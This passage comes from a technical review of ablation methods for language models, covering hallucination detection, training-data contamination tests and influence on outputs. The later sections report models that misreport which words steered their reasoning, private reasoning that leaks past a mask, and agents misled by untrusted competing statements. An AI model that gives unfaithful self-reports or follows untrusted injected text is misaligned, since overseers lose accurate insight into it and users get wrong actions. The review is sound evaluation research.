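MiniCheck weakens the argument for using the gap to save compute. It needs 717 billion operations, 1.7 times as many as the least demanding version of the gap, and has a higher AUC than every version of the detector. The gap's main advantage is that it works with any scorer and needs no checker trained on labelled examples. Adding Bouke's features to the weaker checkers raised their AUC by 0.03 to 0.07, but did not improve the judge or the full-context MiniCheck.

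For each sentence, the detector also suggests a supporting passage, the chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. A judge model rated these chunks for 556 supported sentences and found that 36.9% gave full support and 51.3% gave partial support. For random chunks, the combined rate of full or partial support was 16.4%. Three human annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found that the suggested chunk fully supported 58% of them and at least partly supported 82.5%.

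In Bouke's third check, an entailment model picked the chunk that best implied each sentence. The average entailment was 0.578 for supported sentences and 0.264 for unsupported ones. This shows that the entailment scores are consistent with the labels, but it does not test the detector's suggestion, because the chunk the model picked may not be the one the detector suggests. The other two checks covered only supported sentences. The formula also returns a chunk for an invented sentence, and a reader could take that as a sign of support.

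Measuring the drop for each chunk separately adds little to detection. The largest drop from removing one chunk has an AUC of about 0.71, compared with 0.745 for the drop from removing all of them. Evidence repeated across chunks would produce such a difference, but Bouke did not measure how much repetition the contexts contain.

### Where the detector fails

The weakest results are on RAGBench. Bouke attributes them to answers to which the scorer gives high probability even without the passage, like "Paris" in the running example, whose gap with the true passage is only 0.09. The trained detector reached 0.800 on RAGTruth's own questions, so the task format is not the cause. Memorized answers may not be the whole explanation, because Bouke also cut contexts to 1,800 tokens, which shortened 23.4% of the RAGBench cases and left 72 unsupported passages outside the scored text. Every method,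 including the judge, also did worse on this collection.

An unsupported sentence can also gain probability from the subject of the context. Suppose the passage discusses French cities without mentioning Marseille, and this doubles the probability of the sentence "Marseille is the largest port in France". Its total gap is then 0.69, more than seven times the gap for the well-supported "Paris", so the detector would rank the unsupported sentence as the safer one.

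If two chunks state the same fact, removing either one alone doesn't lower the sentence's probability. If the evidence is divided between chunks, removing one may lower it only slightly. Either way, a detector based on these drops could flag a supported sentence as unsupported. Running the model without any context avoids this problem because it removes all the evidence at once, but it can't show which chunks contained the evidence.

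A separate scorer can also mislead. If it learned a fact in training, the gap will be small even if the writer copied that fact from a passage. This is a bigger problem when someone uses the suggested passage to explain how the writer reached its answer than when they are looking for unsupported text, because support depends only on the answer and its source.

The choice of scorer had modest effects in these studies, but the direction varied. In Bouke's tests, the larger Qwen models did slightly better. Vankov and colleagues chose a small scorer because small models are more likely to follow the context than their memory. When they repeated the test with three abstracts, the AUC fell from 0.88 with the 1-billion-parameter scorer to 0.82 with Llama 3.1 70B.

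Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a correlation of 0.88 to 0.94 between results from small and large models on HotpotQA, which is the closest evidence that one model can stand in for another. Their models belonged to the same family and had similar training, so an auditor who uses an open model to check answers from an unrelated commercial system can't assume the same agreement.

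## Added examples as a test for contaminated training data

A passage does little to raise the probability of an answer that the model learned in training. This effect complicated the earlier comparisons, but it can also help show what the training data contained. If adding some items from a dataset to the context doesn't help a model predict other items from it, the model may have already learned the dataset in training.

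Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions with known answers. If test questions end up in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, the model can answer from memory and its score overstates its ability. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders have to infer what was in it.

### Scoring a dataset with its own items

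Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a test called CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. It has four steps:

1. Score an item alone and average the log-probabilities of its tokens.
2. Put another item from the same dataset, chosen at random, in front of it and score the first item again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second. The result, Δ, is the item's log-probability gap per token.
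4. Repeat for every item, and report the share of items with a negative gap.

For N items, the score is

S = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 78 of 100 items become less probable, the score is 78%. Only the sign of each gap counts, so a fall of 0.001 has the same weight as a fall of 2. This makes scores easier to compare between models, but it also means that a high score can come from very small changes. If each item is an independent trial, the 95% margin of error around 78% is about 8 points with 100 items and under 3 points with 1,000.

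One of the paper's examples uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model Pythia 1.4B was not trained on. Most tokens in a problem about the number of boys and girls in a class became more probable when a problem about ball-game tickets was added as context, presumably because the two problems have a similar structure. The opposite happened with physics abstracts from the Pile, a public text collection that Pythia was trained on. Nearly every token in an abstract about trapping ultracold atoms became less probable when an abstract about a trapped ion came first, although the two subjects are closely related.

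A model that already knows a dataset's format and vocabulary gains little from another example. That alone would scatter the gaps around zero and give a score near 50%, the same as an untrained model's. A score near 100% requires the added example to lower the model's confidence on nearly every item. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that the example disrupts word sequences the model has memorised. As support, they compare this to fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), where even small updates lowered the model's confidence on data it had seen and raised it on unseen data.

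A negative gap may also mean only that the added item did not help enough to offset the disturbance caused by adding text. Random text made translations less probable in the experiments described earlier, and in CoDeC's ablations, context from an unrelated dataset usually made the items less probable too.

### Separation and ablations

The main test covered 13 models with 410 million to 56 billion parameters, all with public training data. For each model, Zawalski and colleagues compared datasets from its training data with datasets published later, including benchmarks, news and product reviews. CoDeC separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for Zlib, the best of three older methods. Zlib compares a text's probability with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

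These AUCs are for whole datasets, so they don't show how well the method classifies a single item.

Nearly all the training datasets scored above 80% and nearly all the unseen ones below 60%. The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because some datasets score fairly high with every model. Adding one item separated the two groups clearly, and adding more widened the gap. Scores were already stable with 100 items per dataset.

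Other ablations show how the score can go wrong:

- **Repetition.** A dataset consisting of one text copied many times scores 0% whether or not the model saw it in training, because the context contains the answer.
- **Mixed sources.** Four unrelated sources that each scored below 20% scored around 50% when combined, because the added item was often irrelevant.
- **Formatting.** Adding labels such as "Question:" that were absent in training lowers the score even for training data.
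- **Chat training.** GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. It kept trying to end the text and switch to a chat reply, so its probabilities fell even when the context was identical to the item.

Model size also affects the test's score. The developers of Qwen 2.5 deliberately included GSM8K's training questions in its training data. The instruction-tuned version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 100% on those questions, but the base versions with 14 and 72 billion parameters scored only 70% and 45%. Zawalski and colleagues argue that larger models rely less on memorisation. That may be true, but a score of 45% would not have revealed that the questions were in the training data.

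### The earlier test, ReCaLL

A year before CoDeC, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, had used a similar comparison for membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Texts that were are called members. ReCaLL places a fixed set of known non-members, P, before each text and computes a ratio:

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | P) / LL(x)

LL is the average log-probability per token, which is negative, so the ratio exceeds 1 when the added text makes x less probable. If LL falls from −2.0 to −2.4, the ratio is 1.2. Xie and colleagues expected members to have higher ratios, because unfamiliar text should disrupt the model's prediction of a memorised passage more than its prediction of a passage it has never seen.

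A ratio above 1 means a negative Δ, so with the same added text, CoDeC's score would be the share of items whose ReCaLL ratio is above 1. But CoDeC draws its added text from the dataset under test and gives one verdict for the whole dataset. It therefore doesn't need known non-members from the test set, a requirement that *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) identifies in ReCaLL's original version.

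On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts, ReCaLL reached an average AUC of 0.90 to 0.91, about 0.15 above the next best method. But WikiMIA uses older texts as members and newer ones as non-members, so a method can do well by detecting differences between old and new text. On MIMIR, which takes both groups from the same sources, ReCaLL's average AUC was only 0.53 to 0.57, depending on the model.

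### An audit that needs only one token

CoDeC requires probability access, which many commercial services do not offer. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, replaced the probabilities with a simpler observation, whether the model's predicted next token matches the real one. (Estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling is another option, discussed later.) At each chosen position j, the auditor supplies the real text up to that point, asks for one token with and without context C, and computes

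δⱼ = 1[correct with C] − 1[correct without C]

The value is +1 if the context corrects a wrong prediction, −1 if it spoils a correct one, and 0 if nothing changes. The contamination score is the share of changes that are for the worse:

S = spoiled / (spoiled + corrected)

In a patent text from the training data of Pythia 410M, context spoiled 11 predictions and corrected 2, for a score of 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, it spoiled 1 and corrected 10, for a score of 0.09.

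Only about 10% of positions change at all, so checking every token would waste most of the calls. The audit checks up to 16 positions per document. Each position must end a run of at least two tokens that also appears in the context, and those with the longest runs are chosen first. The context consists of 100 tokens from each of the three documents in the dataset that share the most words with the tested document. Testing 100 documents takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 calls.

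Lau and colleagues compared the audit with CoDeC and older methods on 11 models with public training data. They ran a second experiment to separate the effect of training from differences between old and new text. They took 16 datasets published after the Pile, chose some at random and fine-tuned models on those, producing 56 model versions. The table gives AUCs. Min-K% uses only a text's least probable tokens.

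| Method | Original models, whole datasets | Original models, single documents | Random fine-tuning, whole datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 0.856 | 0.951 |
| Single-token audit | 0.952 | 0.780 | 0.858 |
| Zlib | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.550 |
| Min-K% | 0.599 | 0.580 | 0.879 |

On the original models, the single-token audit nearly matched CoDeC for whole datasets, even though it discards the probabilities. With thresholds set to flag about 5% of unseen datasets, the audit detected 116 of 129 training datasets and CoDeC detected 110. Both were less accurate on single documents.

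Zlib's performance fell to near chance once membership was random, so some of its earlier success probably came from differences between the datasets. A classifier that read only the text, without any language model, also separated the original seen and unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.718. CoDeC's performance hardly changed with random membership. The single-token audit lost about a tenth of its AUC, and counting correct predictions without context did better, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94. Lau and colleagues expected this, because fine-tuning on a few small datasets makes the model unusually accurate on them. On the original models, counting correct predictions reached only 0.79 with the same number of calls.

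The audit was also run on five models through commercial interfaces, at a total cost of at most $133, but the results were inconclusive. The test relies on prefill, a feature that lets a user write the start of the model's reply so that the model continues a document instead of answering a question. Even with prefill, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded as an assistant about 93% of the time when there was no context, and produced the correct token at only about 1% of positions. Opus scored 1.00 on a set of mathematics problems, but that score came from three changed predictions in one document.

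Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did continue the text, but their scores for likely training data were close to those for material from 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored 0.58 to 0.60 on three collections from the Pile and 0.48 to 0.50 on the newer material, with overlapping margins of error. One reason may be that strong models predict familiar text correctly with or without context, which leaves few changes to count. These results don't establish whether the training data was contaminated.

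### Similar data or the same data

A model can learn a dataset's style and typical content without seeing the items being tested, and this affects the scores from both methods. Zawalski and colleagues state that a high score does not prove a dataset was in the training data, and Lau and colleagues define their score as a measure of similarity to the training data.

The strongest evidence that CoDeC detects similarity comes from scoring OLMo 7B at different stages of its training. Scores for its training datasets rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then stayed nearly constant until step 477,000. At step 10,000, the model had completed only about 2% of its training. If its developers shuffled the data and used most of it only once, as is common, the model had not yet been trained on most of the items CoDeC was scoring, only on similar ones.

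Similarly, after Pythia was fine-tuned on part of MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, the test also gave high scores to MMLU questions the model had not seen. Training on rephrased questions raised the scores of the originals. This sensitivity to related text is useful for judging benchmark results, since training on near-copies can also inflate a model's accuracy, but it makes the test less useful to an author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book. For example, *Colonial Memories*, which Project Gutenberg added to its free online library after the models' training data was collected, had one of the highest scores among the unseen datasets. Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to the many other Gutenberg books in the training data.

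Qwen 2.5 is a partial counterexample. The small version that scored 100% on GSM8K's training questions scored 27% on the test questions, which have the same format. Its developers had removed training questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. So CoDeC can sometimes distinguish seen items from similar unseen ones, although it did not in the MMLU experiment. The amount of training may explain the difference, since fine-tuning on one dataset shapes a model's predictions more than including the same data in a huge mixture.

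The random fine-tuning experiment does not settle the question either. It shows that training on a dataset raises the score, whatever the dataset's age or subject. A smaller test makes this especially clear. Lau and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 410M on GSM8K, on the programming problems in MBPP, on both or on neither:

| Fine-tuned on | Score for GSM8K | Score for MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 |
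| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K only | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| MBPP only | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The scores depend on which dataset the model was trained on, even though the two datasets are easy to tell apart by their wording. But the experiment compares one dataset with another, while a claim about membership in the training data requires comparing seen and unseen items from the same dataset.

### Membership tests on matched texts

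In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this comparison using the public training data of OLMo 2, a family of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For nine kinds of text, including web pages, code and mathematics problems, they took non-members from the same sources as the members. They matched the two groups on word frequencies, and on date and quality where possible, and excluded non-members that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data. A classifier that used only the words had an average AUC of 0.50, so the wording gave almost no clue to membership.

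Under these conditions, the best of 18 membership tests reached an average AUC of 0.68. ReCaLL, which had reached 0.90 on WikiMIA, averaged 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones, so that the two groups again differed in ways unrelated to membership. ReCaLL's AUC rose significantly on four of the seven kinds of text, by up to 0.24, and did not fall significantly on any. For some other methods, the same kind of mismatch raised the AUC on one kind of text and lowered it on another.

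On GSM8K, ReCaLL's result was almost completely reversed, with an AUC of 0.10. Shi, Xiang and colleagues explain that the problems' rigid format turns the added non-members into a demonstration, which improves predictions for members instead of disrupting them. ReCaLL's ratio may exaggerate the reversal. If the demonstration raises every item's average log-probability by 0.1, a member that starts at −0.5 gets a ratio of 0.8 and a non-member that starts at −1.0 gets 0.9. The member then looks less like training data, although both gained equally. CoDeC, which counts only the direction of the change, would treat them alike.

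OLMo-Detect tests neither CoDeC nor the single-token audit, and most of its tests classify single texts, a harder task than classifying a whole dataset. The low AUCs therefore do not refute either method. But ReCaLL is CoDeC's closest relative in the benchmark, and it failed once the members and non-members were alike. A direct check would treat the matched members and non-members of one kind of text as two datasets and give each a CoDeC score. If both scored high, CoDeC would be detecting familiarity with that kind of text, and only a clear difference between them would be evidence of membership. Lau and colleagues consider such splits unsuitable for judging whole datasets, because the two halves share so much wording. That is a reasonable objection if the aim is to measure similarity, but an auditor who accuses a developer of training on particular texts has to show more than that. (Influence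 functions, which also ask about training data, come in a later section.)

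## Irrelevant context, reasoning steps and agents' actions

Some parts of a prompt should have no effect on the output. A remark about one person is not evidence of another person's gender, and an outdated note should not determine who receives an email. If the output probabilities change when a researcher adds or removes such text, the model depends on irrelevant information. Researchers can also ask the model whether the text mattered and compare its reply with the measured effect.

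### A pronoun that belongs to someone else

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, used 360 sentence templates with two people and a missing pronoun, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The model had to choose between "she" and "he". The researchers then added a sentence before the template. In two versions, the mechanic tells the customer that "her" or "his" car will be ready in the morning. That pronoun refers to the customer, so it doesn't indicate the mechanic's gender. Two other versions began with an unrelated sentence, "The sky is blue" or "North is south".

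The models were GPT-OSS 20B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Instead of reading the output probabilities directly, the researchers ran each prompt many times and used the share of feminine answers as an estimate. With only two possible answers, the KL divergence has two terms:

KL = p · log₂( p / p₀ ) + (1 − p) · log₂( (1 − p) / (1 − p₀) )

Here p is the share of feminine answers with the added sentence and p₀ is the share without it. If the share rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the KL divergence is 0.55 bits.

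The sampling affects the size of these values. If a model never chose "she" without the added sentence but chose it even once with it, the formula gives infinity, so an average over templates depends on how the researchers treat such cases. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours probable tokens by squaring the odds between two options. A probability that would rise from 50% to 70% at the normal temperature of 1 rises to 84% at 0.5, and the KL is 0.38 bits instead of 0.12. The divergences therefore aren't comparable with ones calculated from a model's unadjusted probabilities.

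Kumar and colleagues plot the average KL for each model, but in the text they describe only how the averages rank. In every model except Llama, the sentences about the customer changed the answers more than the unrelated sentences did. In all five models, a feminine pronoun had a larger effect than a masculine one, and the models tended to repeat the gender of the preceding pronoun. The comparison between the feminine and masculine versions is the cleanest because they differ in only one word. The unrelated sentences also differ from them in length and in how closely they resemble the test sentence.

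Without an added sentence, every model's choices except Gemma's correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role seems. When a sentence about the other person came first, the correlation disappeared in all of these models except Llama, which still showed a weaker correlation after a masculine pronoun. A test of gender bias that uses isolated sentences may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's behaviour in a longer text.

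The added pronoun is irrelevant only if it is clear which person the blank refers to, and the models often failed to identify that person. When Kumar and colleagues asked them to choose between the two people, accuracy ranged from 45% for Qwen to 74% for Phi-4 and Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shift may therefore come from models confusing the mechanic with the customer, in which case they used the pronoun sensibly but for the wrong person.

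The researchers also tried to rule out simple repetition. For each pair of sentences, they compared how closely the two pronouns matched in each order, then subtracted any general shift towards one gender. A positive remainder, which they call contextuality, appeared in 19% of pairs for Qwen, 22% for Llama, 27% for GPT-OSS, 39% for Gemma and 52% for Phi-4. However, the formula in the paper multiplies the two pronouns' separate probabilities, which can never give a positive remainder, so the percentages presumably come from joint probabilities. Even then, a model that copied the first pronoun more often in one order than in the other would count as contextual, so the analysis rules out only repetition that is equally frequent in both orders.

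### Words that steer a chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word of it becomes context for the next. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed these words one at a time and measured the effect on later words:

D(t, k) = JSD( P(· | x, W₁ … Wₜ₋₁), P(· | x, W₁ … Wₜ₋₁ without Wₜ₋ₖ) )

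Here x is the prompt, Wₜ is the word whose prediction is measured, and Wₜ₋ₖ is the word k places before it. Most removals had little effect, but removing a few distant words produced sharp peaks, so the effect did not fade steadily with distance.

A large JSD may come from tokens other than the one the model wrote, so Jiang and colleagues use a different rule to select words. A word is a pivot word if removing it changes the most probable next token and either the old or the new most probable token is the one in the chain. In one of their examples, Qwen3.5 4B has written "While they are not a", and the most probable next word is "complete", at 14.4%. Removing an "and" 17 words earlier lowers "complete" to 8.5% and makes "significant" the most probable, at 12.1%.

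The example also shows that a small change can be enough to make a pivot word. The fall in the probability of "complete" contributes only about 0.004 nats to the JSD, whose maximum is 0.69. The order changed because the two words' probabilities were already close, and a model that samples its output would often have written something else anyway. The rule has no minimum JSD, so it counts this case the same as one in which a near-certain prediction loses most of its probability.

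For each pivot word, the researchers then showed the same model the problem, the reasoning so far with the pivot word marked, and the next word. They asked the model whether deleting the marked word would change the next one. If it answered no, its report contradicted the measurement. They tested two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 3 models on 100 questions from each of GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of pivot words, depending on the model and question set, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%.

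Testing every pair of words is expensive. Jiang and colleagues put the cost at roughly the square of the chain's length, although fixed-text scoring could reduce it: one run with a word removed gives the new predictions at every later position, so one run per word would be enough. Their cheaper test removes words from the prompt instead of the chain, and scores the whole response, including the answer:

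Δₖ = | L(prompt without word k) − L(prompt) |

L is the fixed response's average log-probability per token. Like the earlier measure of privacy leakage, Δ ignores the sign of the change. The researchers examined words with a Δ of at least 0.1 nats per token, or at least 20 nats over a 200-token response. The table gives the share of these words that the model called irrelevant, with the number of words in brackets.

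| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 30.0% (293) | 68.0% (269) | 46.0% (137) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 38.5% (174) | 18.0% (50) | 25.0% (8) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.7% (102) | 26.5% (226) | 41.2% (119) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.1% (158) | 19.8% (308) | 9.1% (154) |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Qwen models disagree with the measurement more than Gemma models do in both tests. The response-level figures only partly support this, because Qwen3.5 9B has lower rates than Gemma 3 12B on TruthfulQA and MMLU. Disagreement generally falls as the threshold rises. At 0.3 nats per token, Gemma 3 27B labeled 1.4% of the remaining 73 words on TruthfulQA irrelevant, but Qwen3.5 9B's rate on GSM8K rises to 43.5%.

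### What the self-reports measure

Every word in the word-level test changed the prediction, so the correct answer was always yes. A model that always answered yes would never disagree with the measurement, even if it couldn't identify which words affected its predictions. Gemma's lower disagreement rates could therefore reflect more accurate reports about its own predictions or just a greater tendency to answer yes. Asking about words whose removal didn't change the prediction would distinguish these explanations.

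The response-level question has a different problem. Its instructions state that numbers almost always matter and that words such as "the", "and" and "so" are almost always filler. It also asks whether the response uses the word's value or specific meaning, not whether the response's probability would change. A model that follows these instructions will answer that "and" had no influence, even if it could otherwise have reported one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the bias but did not test a neutral wording. The word-level question has no such guidance, so its results are better evidence about self-report.

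Two other models and human annotators also judged a sample of the pivot words from GSM8K. The model's verdicts agreed with theirs moderately well, with Cohen's kappa between 0.55 and 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that a model answers the question much as any reader would, by judging which words matter to the meaning, rather than by using information about its own computation. In a separate check, three of the paper's authors rated 150 pivot words that Qwen3.5 4B had called irrelevant, with only one annotator per word, and judged 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning. These ratings also concern meaning, and a word that is superfluous to an argument can still affect the wording of the next sentence.

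### Influence or broken text

Removing "sells" from "he sells the eggs" leaves "he the eggs", which few people would write. The model may then assign a higher probability to careless or ungrammatical text, and the measured effect of the word would include that change. Deleting the word also moves every later token to an earlier position.

Jiang and colleagues checked the second effect with another way of removing a word. As a model processes a prompt, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The researchers ran the model on the intact prompt and then set one word's keys and values to zero, which leaves all positions unchanged. They used both methods to find the most influential word among those the model had labeled irrelevant. On GSM8K, the methods picked the same word for 90.3% of questions with Qwen3.5 4B and 92.0%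 with Gemma 3 12B.

A shift in position therefore explains little of the ranking. The check is also some evidence that broken grammar isn't the main cause, since the model had processed the rest of the prompt with the word in place. But zeroing also creates an unusual state, because the position still receives attention but contributes nothing. It also leaves traces of the word in the numbers stored for later tokens. The check covered only the choice of prompt words, and the word-level disagreement rates were still measured only by deletion. Replacing "and" with "plus", or one function word with another that fits, would test those rates more directly.

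The researchers also used zeroing to improve answers. They zeroed the most influential of the words the model had labeled irrelevant, then had the model answer again. This raised Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.3% to 81.2%. Zeroing the most influential word regardless of its label cut accuracy to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number needed for the calculation. The model's labels are therefore useful for sorting words by meaning, even though they poorly predict the effect of deleting a word. Gains were smaller elsewhere, and average accuracy over five question sets rose by 1.1 to 3.9 points, depending on the model.

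These gains do not show that the muted words were irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues left "sentences", "at", "then" and "final" out of their word clouds because these words, which came from the instructions around the question, were muted so often. If "sentences" was part of a length limit, muting it could have helped with arithmetic by letting the model reason for longer.

### Swapping in another sample's reasoning

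Substitution avoids the gap that deletion leaves. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, Lorup (2026) applied substitution to a 7-billion-parameter model that plays both a proposer and a verifier. Each role writes private reasoning and then a public statement. In one version of the model, a mask prevents the verifier from reading the proposer's private text. Lorup tested whether that text influenced the verifier anyway.

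The test replaces the private block X with a block X′ from another sample. The public statement P and the continuation T stay the same, and fixed-text scoring gives the change:

Δ = (1/n) · [ ln p(T | X, P) − ln p(T | X′, P) ]

Here n is the number of tokens in T. The value is positive if the continuation is more probable after the original reasoning than after the borrowed reasoning.

Simpler tests had failed to distinguish the versions with and without the mask. The verifier's text shared four-word sequences with the proposer's private text in 84% of masked cases, but mostly because both roles were solving the same problem and wrote down the same equations. Lorup also planted random strings in the private text, but the verifier never repeated them, even without the mask. The likelihood test did distinguish the two versions, detecting influence in 54.4% of cases without the mask and 13.6%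 with it.

Lorup defines influence as any Δ above zero, but these early figures make more sense with the threshold of 0.05 nats per token that the later results use. Pure noise would put about half of all values above zero, so 54.4% would hardly be evidence of influence. The later results also resemble the early ones. They cover three versions of the masked model and 13,734 comparisons:

| Model version | Proposer's reasoning affects verifier | Verifier's reasoning affects proposer |
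|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 39.0% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 39.3% | 6.9% |

The two columns are not exactly symmetrical because the verifier speaks second. In 82–95% of the reverse comparisons, Lorup therefore had to add a short bridging text and generate another turn for the proposer.

The influence got past the mask through the model's internal representations of the public statement. The statement's words were identical in both runs, but the model had computed their representations with different private reasoning in context, and the verifier has access to those representations. When Lorup also stopped the public tokens from drawing on the private ones, Δ was exactly zero in every comparison. The design guarantees that result, since no path then remained from the replaced text to the continuation, but it confirms that the influence had passed through the public tokens.

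Both runs contain a block of reasoning in the same format, so the swap controls for the presence of such text. Lorup also matched the blocks' lengths in tokens so that the later text kept its position. This matching mattered less than the paper suggests. The rates in the two directions were 22.2% and 5.1% before matching and 25.3% and 2.0% after, with the same average. The swap also controls for facts that the verifier could work out from the question alone, because these should be about as probable after either block.

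Swapping in reasoning about a different problem may lower the probability of the continuation because that reasoning doesn't lead naturally to the public statement that follows it. Δ therefore compares reasoning that fits the statement with reasoning that doesn't, whereas deletion compares a text with a damaged version of it. The borrowed reasoning is at least fluent, unlike the random tokens in the earlier translation experiment. A stricter test would use reasoning from a different attempt at the same problem.

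### Sources without authority

An AI agent acts by choosing a tool, such as a function that sends an email, and filling in its arguments. Its context can mix the user's request with database records, old notes and text from strangers. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, asked whether an agent's choices depend on sources that have no authority to determine them. Which sources have authority depends on the choice. An outdated address in an agent's memory has no bearing on whether to send an email, but the agent could use it in place of the correct recipient's address.

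The study used 450 tasks, each with eight removable pieces of evidence and three choices to examine: one tool and two arguments. For each choice, a piece of evidence was labelled valid if it came from a source with authority and supported the right answer, invalid if it came from a source without authority and suggested a rival answer, and neutral otherwise. Independent annotators agreed with 78.9% of the labels in a sample, so some boundaries between labels are debatable.

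In the main experiment, Liao and colleagues added one statement to a complete context that contained no invalid evidence. They marked the statement's source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external, and kept the wording otherwise identical. Some statements supported the right answer, while others competed with it, for example by calling for the agent to cancel an order when the right action was an exchange. The score for the right answer was the sum of its tokens' log-odds. On average, a competing statement lowered this score by 2.08 if marked trusted and by 1.10, about half as much, if marked untrusted.

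Changing the marker changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. The table covers the cases with a competing statement, and every column except the last gives the percentage of wrong choices.

| Model | No added statement | Trusted competitor | Untrusted competitor | Choice changes with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
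| Mistral Small 24B | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5 | 31.7 | 28.1 | 15.0 |
| All | 6.7 | 12.2 | 9.5 | 5.4 |

Changing the marker from trusted to untrusted turned 4.0% of choices from wrong to right and only 1.2% from right to wrong. Most of the changes therefore came from models discounting a source as they should, and the 5.4% should not be read as an error rate. A low figure in the last column can also mean that the statement misleads a model whichever marker it has. Qwen3 30B, for example, made about the same number of errors with either marker, three times as many as without the statement. Comparing an untrusted competitor with no added statement measures unwanted influence better, and on that comparison the overall error rate rose from 6.7% to 9.5%.

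These runs included a rule that stated which sources the agent could rely on. Without the rule, untrusted competitors led to errors in 14.9% of cases. The marker is only a label in the prompt, so the experiment does not show how agents treat text that arrives through a real search or memory system.

A second experiment removed valid evidence. In one task, the user authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3 4B chose two with the full context, four without the user's authorisation, and two again when the old preference was also removed. Choices went from right to wrong to right in this way in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. But Qwen3 4B's overall error rate after a piece of valid evidence was removed was 27.4% with the invalid evidence and 27.3% without it. Removing the invalid evidence must therefore have made about as many correct choices wrong as it corrected.

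### Interactions and single removals

The bag example shows why removing one piece at a time can miss an influence. While the user's authorisation is present, the old preference may have no visible effect. Liao and colleagues therefore scored the right answer with all 256 combinations of the eight pieces and calculated interaction scores. For two pieces, a and b, the score is

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

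where v is the answer's score with only those pieces present. It measures what the two do together beyond the sum of their separate effects. For the two passages that both name Lyon, the interaction is −2.56 because the second adds nothing to the first, an overlap that leave-one-out ablation misses.

Invalid evidence accounted for 14.9% of the total strength when Liao and colleagues counted only single pieces, and was involved in 34.5% when they included the strongest interactions of two and three. They conclude that single-piece scores miss much of the influence. However, most of the increase arises because each piece belongs to many groups. About one piece in eight was invalid, and one piece in eight makes up 12.5% of the single pieces but belongs to 29 of the 92 possible groups of up to three, or 32%. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the share for groups was still 28.4%.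 The measured share is about six points higher than that, which is a real excess but much smaller than the 19.6-point rise in the raw figures.

Even this excess depends on missing evidence. Liao and colleagues divided each interaction's strength among its members, so that an invalid piece would not get credit for the whole group. The excess then averaged 2.7 points over incomplete contexts and was slightly negative close to the full context. Invalid pieces were involved less often than other evidence in the same competing role. The interaction scores therefore identify competing evidence, whether or not it has authority.

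For predicting what happens when invalid evidence is removed from the full context, single removals worked much better. Their rank correlation with the resulting change in score was 0.65, against 0.04 for the interaction shares. Interactions added something when valid evidence was already missing. There, a simple measure of score change predicted which choices would differ with an AUC of 0.849, and adding the interaction scores raised it to 0.868. That is a small gain for 256 runs per choice, compared with nine for leave-one-out. (A rougher check on GPT-4o comes later.)

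Liao and colleagues also compared deleting pieces of evidence with replacing them with placeholders. Over 90 choices, the average share of interactions involving invalid evidence hardly changed, from 35.8% to 35.3%. For individual choices, the share changed by 7.4 points on average, and the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.76. The removal method therefore matters little for an average over many tasks, but it can change the explanation of a single action.

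## What gradients, influence functions and internal logits add

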